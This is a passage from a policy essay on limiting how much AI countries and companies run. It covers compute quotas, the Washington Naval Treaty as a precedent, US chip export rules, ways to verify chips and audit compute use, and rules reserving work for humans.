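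Power can shift even if this ratio stays constant, because AI workers are only part of a workforce. Suppose A and B also have 100 million human workers each, and AI can do any job. At the start, A has 105 million workers in total and B has 101 million, a lead of 4%. Once each country has 100 times as many AI workers, A has 600 million workers and B has 200 million. That takes 3.3 years if AI workforces quadruple every year, 6.6 years if they double, and more than 20 years if they grow by 25%. A stricter limit on growth gives B more time to respond, but A's workforce still ends up three times as large as B's.

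Slower growth also means that B takes longer to reach A's current level. At fourfold annual growth, B gets there in 14 months. At 25% a year, it takes more than seven years. If A used its first 5 million AI workers to attack B's computer networks, B would have to wait that long to have as many AI workers defending them.

A treaty could shrink the lead only by letting the weaker country grow faster. If A may only double each year while B may quadruple, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.5 after one year and to 1.25 after two, and B overtakes A a few months later. The treaty would need a rule for ending B's faster growth, and A would have to trust B to accept it. Aarne and Petrie, who proposed the cap on each country's total compute, also suggest that leading states could share access to their best models, perhaps at a market price. That would narrow the gap in the quality of the AI each country uses,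 but not in how much AI it can run.

### Who gains from each way of dividing a quota

Negotiators who limit totals have to decide each country's share. They could base shares on what countries already have, make them equal, or set them by population. The result also depends on whether they are dividing chips or robots, because China's lead in robots is about as large as the American lead in chips. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about two million industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, roughly five times the American number.

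The table divides 600 units of compute and 600 robots between the two countries, assuming a 5-to-1 lead in each and populations of 340 million and 1.4 billion.

| Rule | Compute: United States / China | Robots: United States / China |
|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 500 / 100 | 100 / 500 |
| Equal shares | 300 / 300 | 300 / 300 |
| Population | 117 / 483 | 117 / 483 |

American negotiators would want compute divided by present holdings and robots divided equally. Chinese negotiators would want compute divided by population, and could accept dividing robots by either population or present holdings, since the results are so similar. If both sides settled on present holdings for everything, each would keep its strength. This may be the easiest compromise, but it would reward whoever built the most before the starting date.

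The two countries would also disagree about how much compute each has. Estimates of the American lead run from about 5 to 1 to Parrack's 9 to 1. If a total of 600 units were divided in proportion to current compute, China's quota would be 100 units at 5 to 1 and 60 at 9 to 1.

A limit on yearly growth restrains only those who could otherwise exceed it. Epoch AI found that companies usually build a robot factory in 10 to 12 months in China, and sometimes in 6 to 9, but need more than two years in most Western countries. A tight cap on the growth of robot production would therefore restrain China long before it affected the United States.

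Forecasts conflict on whether China will narrow the American lead in AI compute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, assumes that the American share of the world's AI compute will slip from 87% in 2026 to 84% by the end of the decade, while China's rises from 11% to almost 16%. That would cut the ratio from about 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the American lead fragile because power grids, permitting rules and political opposition are slowing construction. ARI's *The Weakest Link* argues that China's energy supply and central planning may put it in a better position to expand. By contrast, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects China to get less than 10% of new compute. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, adds that Chinese AI companies need less compute. A country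 has reason to put off a deal that divides chips by present holdings if it expects its share to grow, and to sign soon if it expects its share to shrink.

The two governments also want AI for different purposes. Chan (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are trying to spread AI through many industries rather than build human-level general AI. A limit on training or research might therefore hurt China less than a limit on robots. A limit on all compute could also hurt the American economy more than China's. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan suggested on the forum LessWrong that China might even gain if both countries lost their chips, because its economy may depend on them less.

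Some Americans would reject equal shares on principle. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and that the main task now is to avoid squandering their advantage. By contrast, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" a lead through chip design, cloud computing and frontier models. If the lead is temporary, a treaty that protected half of it might be worth more than an unlimited race.

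Equal totals of compute would not guarantee equal power either. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures a country's power in AI by its total compute and by how many leading models it can field from each generation. The paper compares this to air power, where a small fleet of the latest fighters can do well against a larger fleet of old ones. Naval powers once tried to limit both the number and the quality of their warships.

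### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
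|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also barred any new capital ship from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns of more than 16 inches in calibre. Under the tonnage limits, the United States could therefore have 15 battleships of the largest size, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. Without the limit on size, Japan could have put its tonnage into a few giant ships that outgunned every other ship. The United States could have built as many 35,000-ton ships as it could pay for if the treaty had limited only their size. The size limit worked like a capability cap on AI, and the tonnage limit like a scale cap.

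The ratios came out of a wider bargain. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%, as American codebreakers had expected from reading its telegrams. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. This suited Japan, whose navy had one ocean to defend while the other two had several. The countries also argued about the starting point. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans considered unfinished, and the United States and Britain each got two more ships in exchange. Countries negotiating limits on compute could make similar trades, such as accepting a smaller share of chips for a larger share of robots.

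For battleships, the treaty worked for almost 15 years. The three largest navies scrapped dozens of ships and began no new battleships until 1937, apart from two that Britain had negotiated the right to build.

After the Washington Naval Treaty, competition moved to ships whose numbers it did not limit. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not restrict how many a navy could build. All five signatories then built cruisers of almost exactly that size, and some Italian and Japanese ones were secretly heavier. Carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards the treaty's limit on carriers, so Japan designed the *Ryujo* to be smaller than that. Similarly, a developer could build a 49-megawatt data centre to avoid New York's 50-megawatt threshold. Navies also rebuilt their old battleships with better engines and protection, much as AI companies get more work from the same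 chips. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers, submarines and small carriers.

The countries took eight years to close these gaps. If AI efficiency triples every year, a similar gap in a compute treaty would matter much sooner.

The treaty ended because Japan refused to keep accepting a smaller share, which many of its naval officers found humiliating. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. But the treaty had probably restrained the United States more, because the American economy was several times as large. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by 70%, and American shipyards then built far more than Japan's could. Japan had left the treaty even though the ratio of 5 to 3 was better for it than an unlimited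 race. A compute ratio that Chinese leaders found humiliating might be just as fragile, even if it gave China a larger share than it could win in open competition.

### American quotas on AI chips

The United States has set national quotas on AI chips, but it acted alone and to protect its own lead. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, 18 countries could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and all the others faced caps. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the caps were meant to reduce the number of surplus chips that could reach China. Companies in the capped countries could import more if they cut their supply-chain ties with China and met strict conditions.

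The rule gave every country in the middle group the same basic allowance, about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027. Switzerland and India were both in this group, so Switzerland would have had one chip for every 180 people and India one for every 29,000. The rule also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Rhodium Group inferred that one of its aims was to preserve American dominance in training frontier models.

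These caps never had much effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That same month, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The formal repeal came in late 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

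A different rule limited the number of chips sold to China. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its presumption against selling China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and now considers each application separately. Like the naval treaty, the rule limits both quality and quantity. A chip qualifies only if its arithmetic speed and memory speed are below set levels, and total shipments of that product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

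The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated how many chips this allows China to buy. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, China could buy half of those 1.7 million, or 850,000. A similar chip from AMD would bring the total to almost 900,000. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated about 890,000 and concluded that these sales would seriously boost Chinese frontier AI. CNAS thought the total could reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if officials approved every type of chip that the rule newly allows.

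An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these figures can be compared with the world's stock. If China has 11% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were running at the end of 2025, it has about 1.8 million. Another 890,000 would increase that by half. If the American stock stayed the same, the American lead would fall from about 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

The 50% limit does not fix the ratio between the two countries' total compute. It applies to each product separately, so China could buy up to half as many of each permitted chip as American companies do. It does not count the newer chips that American companies buy or the chips that China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, argue that the rules should focus on keeping America's total compute ahead instead of keeping Chinese chips a generation behind. In effect, they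 want the government to limit scale instead of quality.

By December 2026 the quota had little left to restrict. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the third quarter. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the estimated quota. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips and that its sales forecast included none.

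A quota on shipments also does not limit the chips that a country's companies rent abroad. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that use controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China now need a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. An international agreement on national quotas would have the same problem, and its negotiators would have to choose whether to count chips by location or by user.

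### Concentration among companies

Within a country, the effect of a cap depends on who gets the permits. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the best-known models, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the two companies and Elon Musk's xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running.

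Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have most of the world's usable compute by 2028, and says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is already for them. He reasons that they earn more from each chip and can therefore outbid everyone else. By his figures, compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt.

The same advantage would help the leading companies in an auction of permits. A company that earned $50 million per megawatt could pay up to $35 million or $40 million for permission to run one more, while a rival that earned $20 million could pay at most $10 million. Without a cap, the rival might still get chips once factories had expanded, but if the number of permits were fixed, each one the leader bought would be unavailable to everyone else. If the government instead gave out permits in proportion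 to the chips companies already had, it would protect today's leaders, and newcomers would have to buy permits from the companies they wanted to compete with. Plan A's tradable permits would carry this risk, although its requirement to publish research would help smaller companies.

A limit per company would have the opposite effect. The table applies a limit of 1 million H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five leading developers used in December 2025.

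| Developer | Estimated compute (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 43% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 37% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 16% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | None |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | None |

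OpenAI's lead over SpaceXAI would fall from 2.8 to 1 to 1.6 to 1. The three largest developers would release about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which other companies could rent, so the limit would spread compute without reducing the total. The limit would also be hard to draft. A limit on chip owners would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, while a limit on users would still let Amazon and Microsoft own as many chips as they liked and decide who could rent them. A company could also split itself into several firms that each stayed below the limit.

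Limits on American companies could even weaken the United States as a whole. If the Chinese government pooled all of its country's compute, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on the estimate above, it would have almost twice as much as any American company could use under the limit, even though the United States has about eight times as much compute as China in total. The American government could pool compute too, but this would create the concentration of power that the limit was supposed to prevent.

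Permits would also give officials new influence over companies, because they could favour the government's supporters when deciding who may run AI. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's armed forces consisted largely of AI, whoever controlled those systems would in practice control the country. To keep power from concentrating within a country, a limit would therefore have to cover government agencies as well as companies, and a court or another body independent of the executive would have to enforce it.

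## Can limits on running AI be measured and enforced?

A quota or permit system works only if someone can find out how much AI each country or company is running. That is hard, because people can run a model in far more places than they can train one. But a scale cap can still work if inspectors miss a few thousand instances, since its purpose is to prevent tens of millions.

### Why running AI is harder to police than training it

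Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips working on one task, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), but a cluster of only a few chips can then run the finished model. During training, the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, so developers usually connect them with very fast cables. Copies of the model doing separate jobs have nothing to exchange, so a company can run ten thousand of them equally well in one building or across a hundred cities.

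A useful site can therefore be very small. On the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI, one rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, about the size of a large wardrobe, could match about 4,400 workers if it never stood idle.

Inference also looks like ordinary cloud work. An AI instance planning a cyberattack does the same kind of arithmetic on the same chips as one answering customers' emails, and sends out similar amounts of text. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents but may not know what the work is for. Customers can also divide a job into pieces that each fall below a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that this splitting can probably be detected. Their method relies on what cloud providers can observe, so it would be less useful against a company that owns its chips.

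A government could order OpenAI to run fewer instances of its models, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have no provider to regulate. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If thousands of people hold copies, the government would have to limit their chips instead.

Many plans for restraining AI development avoid these problems by not limiting inference. The agreement Barnett considers and MIRI's Plan S would both ban large training runs but let people keep running existing models. Inspectors could help enforce such a ban by removing the fast cables between racks. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than a day, but the text that instances read and write would still get through easily. Removing the cables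 would not help enforce a scale cap, which has to limit inference itself.

Limits are easier to measure and enforce because a very large AI workforce needs a great many chips. To match 10 million workers around the clock, a company would need about 390,000 H100s on the earlier assumptions. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would use about 540 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Few companies can make such chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), researchers at Oxford made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology.

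### Following chips from the factory

A government that wanted to cap compute could start by requiring every factory to record how many AI chips it makes and who buys them. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this would be the easy part of Plan A, because only a few companies design the chips and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, can manufacture them. Outsiders can already estimate much of the output. Epoch AI calculated that Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much compute as in the second.

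The records become less reliable once chips change hands. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. In *Covert Compute* (2026), Kondi used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Records can therefore expose smuggling, but in these cases probably only after the chips had arrived.

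A treaty might work better than export controls because the importing country's government would have promised to help. But a government that wanted a secret reserve could leave smuggled chips off its declaration, because the other side would have the poorest records of them.

Location checks could narrow this gap. In one version, a trusted computer at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which stops another machine from answering in its place. Someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

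Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are increasingly interested in location checks, and cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Under a scale cap, the checks could confirm that a chip is still in its licensed data centre, and inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped replying. The checks would not show how heavily a chip is being used or who is using it over the internet.

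### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can estimate how much compute a large data centre holds without entering it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware and had about 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

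Inspectors on site could count the racks and compare serial numbers with the factory's records. They could also copy a random sample of the data entering and leaving each rack, then rerun that work on separate machines to check that the declared model produced the declared text. A cap on tokens would need something like this, because the number of chips sets only an upper limit on how many tokens they can produce. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting this kind of evidence from the network instead of from the chips, so that neither country would have to trust the other's hardware. The design also aims to keep users' text private.

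Limits on running AI are harder to measure and enforce at military sites. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to let a rival inspect data centres that serve their armed forces, and that they may build up hidden stocks of chips if they anticipate a ban. However, there is a precedent for inspections between enemies in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites.

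No single check has to be perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from cryptography to countries that want to cheat without anyone noticing. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret data centre were worth 10 to a government, which would lose 15 if caught. Inspectors would need more than a two-thirds chance of detecting the data centre to deter the government from building it. Three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of detection, would together have an 87.5% chance. But if other countries were unwilling to punish the cheat, as Davidson feared under Plan A, the loss might fall to 5, and even certain detection would not be a deterrent.

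### Chips that meter their own use

A more ambitious approach is to build the meter into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the security processor that Aarne and Petrie later discussed in connection with caps on national compute. A sealed case would hold the AI chip and this small processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

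The second processor could block certain computations that lack a valid licence, and could disable the chip unless the owner installed an update regularly, perhaps every three months. A regulator enforcing a scale cap might use these functions to sell each company a set number of chip-hours and stop its chips once those hours had been used. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants the hardware to report its computation to both the chip's custodian and an international agency.

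A regulator could meter chips without seeing what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues explain that many devices could combine their signed records into one statement, for example that training a model used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact amount or the method. A similar statement could give a company's total inference for the month.

Nobody can enforce a treaty with these devices yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that engineers can build some version, but they expect early ones to compromise on security, and a device used between rival states would have to resist tampering by them. Chips already in use lack these devices. That would matter less over time if computing capacity kept growing at the rate Emberson measured in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At 3.3-fold growth a year, today's chips would make up only 9% of the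 world's AI compute after two years, so a rule that covered only new chips would soon cover most of it.

### How an audited disclosure would work

A company's own records can show how it uses its chips. Lifland explains that auditors would have to check whether the compute they can see is divided as the company claims, and whether the company has other compute they cannot see. Chip records, location checks and inspections mostly help with the second check, while the disclosure scheme that Larsen and Dean published in November 2026 mainly deals with the first.

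The scheme starts with a log of everything the company runs. For each job, the company records the chip hours used, the type of chip, when the job ran and for whom. Entries for research jobs also list the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for inference jobs list the model and the number of tokens. They also include the text of the exchange, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

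Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. AI systems and human staff would share the sorting. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines and new racks it has not yet switched on.

The company then publishes a summary giving the share of compute in each category, the method, the likely error and any discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 research projects that it classified as having little effect on capabilities. These are picked at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. The auditor checks the disclosure against the underlying records.

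The random sample could catch much of the mislabelling. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects was mislabelled would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45% in any one report but over 99% across eight. These figures assume that the descriptions are honest and that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project.

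Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures where false statements are penalized. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later moving to financial disclosures, where misreporting carries more serious liability. They expect this liability would make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to get around it. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. A company's classifications could also gradually become too generous without anyone intending to deceive, or the company could have research done on someone else's compute. They estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under this pressure. The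 highest of several levels of audit assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) should likewise withstand deception by the company.

The 6% figure is a forecast about a proposal, but it gives an idea of how much a good audit might miss. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company allowed to use 15% for capabilities research could actually be using 21%. With compute growing fourfold a year, the extra research would shorten the delay from the cap by about three months, from roughly a year to nine or ten months.

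A 6% error would do less damage to a cap on total compute. If efficiency triples each year, the same chips can support 6% more AI workers in less than three weeks. A regulator who counted the chips perfectly but ignored efficiency gains when setting the cap would soon make a much larger error than the auditors.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, as Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get the technology ready to monitor the chips once they are in inspected data centres.

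The smuggling estimates suggest that 98.5% may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Smugglers may have taken 660,000 to China, which is 3.3% of that total and more than twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go missing. Inspectors would still find some of these chips, because a smuggled chip in a large data centre is no harder to see than a legal one.

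The size of the hidden AI workforce depends on who is hiding the chips. The table assumes Parrack's nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute, that the two countries together have all the chips, and that the hidden chips are in use half the time. It uses the same number of tokens per chip and per worker as the calculation for OpenAI.

| Who hides 1.5% of its chips | Hidden H100-equivalents | Effective AI workforce |
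|---|---|---|
| China, with 2 million | 30,000 | 0.4 million |
| United States, with 18 million | 270,000 | 3.5 million |
| Both countries, with 20 million | 300,000 | 3.9 million |
| Both countries, after two more years of growth at 3.3-fold | 3.3 million | 42 million |

A hidden workforce of 42 million would be large, but it would equal about 1.5% of the 2.8 billion workers the legal chips could support. A scale cap meant to slow the growth of whole economies could tolerate an error of that size.

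The same chips would threaten a capability cap much more. Even China's 30,000 chips are within Barnett's range for training a frontier model, although future models will probably need more. One secret model above the cap would break it, and its owners could then copy the model onto other chips. This is why Alexander worries about hidden chips mainly as a way to build more capable AI.

A strict scale cap could make hidden chips more important, however. If governments cut legal compute to less than 4% of its original level over three years to offset growing efficiency, the hidden 1.5% would stay the same size and come to equal about 40% of the legal total. Its owners could then run about 40% more AI workers than the agreement allowed. If the cap instead let legal compute grow fourfold a year, the hidden share would shrink to less than 0.1% after two years.

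Some dangerous work, such as hacking, also needs few chips, and 400,000 hidden AI workers could do a lot of it. But finding every hidden chip would not remove this danger, because a government could assign legal AI workers to the same job unless inspectors could see what they were doing.

### Home computers and open-weight models

People could also run AI on ordinary phones and computers, which no proposed register covers. For training, this is a small problem. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used special AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could organise in secret.

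Unlike training, running AI does not require machines to work together. A laptop cannot hold a leading model, whose weights may take up 500 gigabytes, but it can run a much smaller one. If a home computer generated 29 tokens a second all day, and each token were as useful as one from a leading model, it would match one worker, and 100 million such computers would match 100 million workers. Small models are less useful than that today, but they improve as developers find ways to do more with less compute. The computers would have 100 million different owners, so they would shift little power to anyone unless a company or a criminal group gained control of many of them.

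Plan A suggests limiting production of consumer hardware with tradable permits, or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI, if production seems likely to reach about twice its present level. At current rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. The redesign would do little to enforce a scale cap, since a chip that cannot train a model may still be able to run one.

Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but would not hunt for copies of old ones. The plan's requirement that companies publish their research would partly make up for this, because others with enough compute could build similar models. Alexander considers the ban a real loss of freedom, and worries that a less idealistic government might adopt it without the publishing requirement.

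### The surveillance objection

Several critics called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replied that the rules resemble American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and the pharmacies that buy from them register and accept inspections, but most people never notice, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register. A chip expert whom Alexander consulted guessed that this would move the chip industry from the 20th to the 95th percentile of American industries by strictness of regulation, while Alexander guessed from the 40th to the 75th.

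He also pointed out that the Trump administration had already introduced similar rules in January 2026 as part of its policy on selling chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to verify who their customers are, ensure that those customers check their own clients, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing.

This reply is convincing for a cap on the number of chips, because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's messages. It is weaker for rules that depend on what the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean's log would hold the text of many customers' exchanges. AI companies often keep such text already, but an auditor with access to it would be another party who could misuse or leak it. Governments could reduce this risk by letting auditors see only totals and small random samples, but then the auditors would catch less cheating.

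Alexander's comparison with medicines also leaves out who could shut off the chips. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could do so, and a Brazilian hospital that relied on AI running on those chips could lose the service because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups set the rules on a chip, from its owner alone to a quorum of states. A quorum would be harder for one government to abuse, but requiring several states to agree would also make it slower to stop a violation.

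### Whether governments will keep the ability to enforce limits

Governments may not be able to wait until the danger is clear to limit AI. In August 2026, Barnett, who works at MIRI, argued that they could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all later agreed that they should. Chips could spread to too many places for anyone to find them all. Better algorithms could let small clusters do what only large ones can do now. Estimates of how much the compute needed for a given ability falls each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold. A company could also train a dangerous model, and no country could then prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

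Barnett thinks some of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse and that nobody can tell in advance which one will be decisive, so he recommends early steps that cost little. Governments could put location checks on new chips, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and encourage small customers to rent compute from large cloud companies instead of buying chips.

That last step would make the chips easier to count, but it would also concentrate their ownership, which is one of the things limits on scale are meant to prevent. Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and sending small buyers to them would give them even more control over who can run AI.

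Barnett's warning concerns preventing dangerous models, and even a modest number of missing chips could be enough to defeat restrictions meant to do that. For a cap on how much AI is run, the share of chips that are missing matters more than the number. Chips that escape tracking this year will be a small part of the total in a few years if new ones stay under control. Counting the world's compute could therefore remain feasible long after it had become impossible to prevent every secret training run.

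But Barnett also warns that governments will find restraint harder to impose once businesses, armies and ordinary people depend on AI. This problem is worse for a scale cap than for a rule against training more capable models, which would let everyone keep the AI they already used. If a government imposed a tight scale cap after firms had replaced much of their staff with AI, it would have to take working systems away from them, and some firms might no longer employ anyone who could do the work.

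## Could the share of work given to AI be limited directly?

A government could keep firms from losing those skills by requiring people to keep doing part of the work. This limit on delegation does not require counting the world's chips. Lawmakers also have experience to draw on, because unions, licensed professions and safety regulators have fought for more than a century over who may do which job.

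### Forms the limit can take

The most literal limit would be a minimum human share of work. A law might require people to work at least half of a firm's hours or make at least half of its decisions. No country appears to have applied such a percentage to AI.

Governments can also reserve occupations for people. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments could also reserve the jobs of judges, police officers and soldiers, so that a ruler would still depend on people who can refuse orders. The United States has about two million soldiers and police officers, a little over 1% of its workforce, so reserving those jobs would cost far less than capping AI across the economy. The protection would be weaker if AI did all the intelligence work and planning, because officers would then have only the AI's account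 of events.

A looser rule lets AI do the work but requires a human operator to be present or a person to sign off on the result before it takes effect.

A ratio limits how many AI agents a firm may run per employee, and it comes closest to a scale cap. If the limit were 100 agents per person and each agent did one person's work, OpenAI would need 110,000 staff to run the 11 million AI workers its chips might support. But a ratio has the same weakness as a cap on instances, because agents differ so much in speed.

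Finally, a government can bar the newest models from certain work while allowing older ones. Several proposals for AI research take this form.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Any rule about a share has to specify what it is a share of. For example, a software firm might have 50 engineers, with AI writing 90% of the code and people making every decision to release it. The table gives invented but plausible figures for one month.

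| What the rule counts | People | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| Hours people would have needed to do the same work | 8,000 | 24,000 | 75% |
| Hours actually worked or run | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Payments (wages and AI fees) | $750,000 | $50,000 | 6% |
| Release decisions | 40 | 0 | 0% |

If the law required people to do at least half the work, the firm would break it by the first two measures and comply easily by the others.

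Value added, the measure economists might prefer, would not show how much of the work AI does. Statisticians calculate a firm's value added as the value of its output minus what it buys from other companies. If this firm rents its AI, the AI's share of the firm's value added is zero by definition. If it ran an open-weight model on its own chips, the AI's contribution would appear as profit, mixed with the return on everything else the firm owns.

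Some of the measures can also fall while AI does the same amount of work. If the price of AI fell tenfold, AI's share of payments would drop from 6% to less than 1% for the same work. A faster chip would cut the hours AI runs. The firm could also meet a quota on hours by keeping engineers at their desks with little to do.

The share of decisions made by AI depends on what one chooses to count as a decision. Each of the 40 releases contains hundreds of smaller choices, such as how to store a password or what to do when a payment fails. If AI made 9,500 of 10,000 such choices, it would have made 95% of the decisions, even though people still made all the ones that could stop the product from shipping.

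Shares also need not add up to 100%, because the same output can depend on both AI and people. This firm would produce about a quarter as much without AI and release nothing without people, so in this sense each is responsible for most of the output.

The right measure of AI's share of the work depends on what the rule is for. A government worried about wages should look at payments. One that wants people to be able to take over if the AI fails should look at how many hours engineers spend writing code themselves. One that wants to keep control should look at who can stop a release and how much they know when they decide.

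### Trains, docks and trucks

Existing labour rules mostly require a person in a particular seat or forbid a particular machine, rather than setting percentages. An inspector can check either at a glance.

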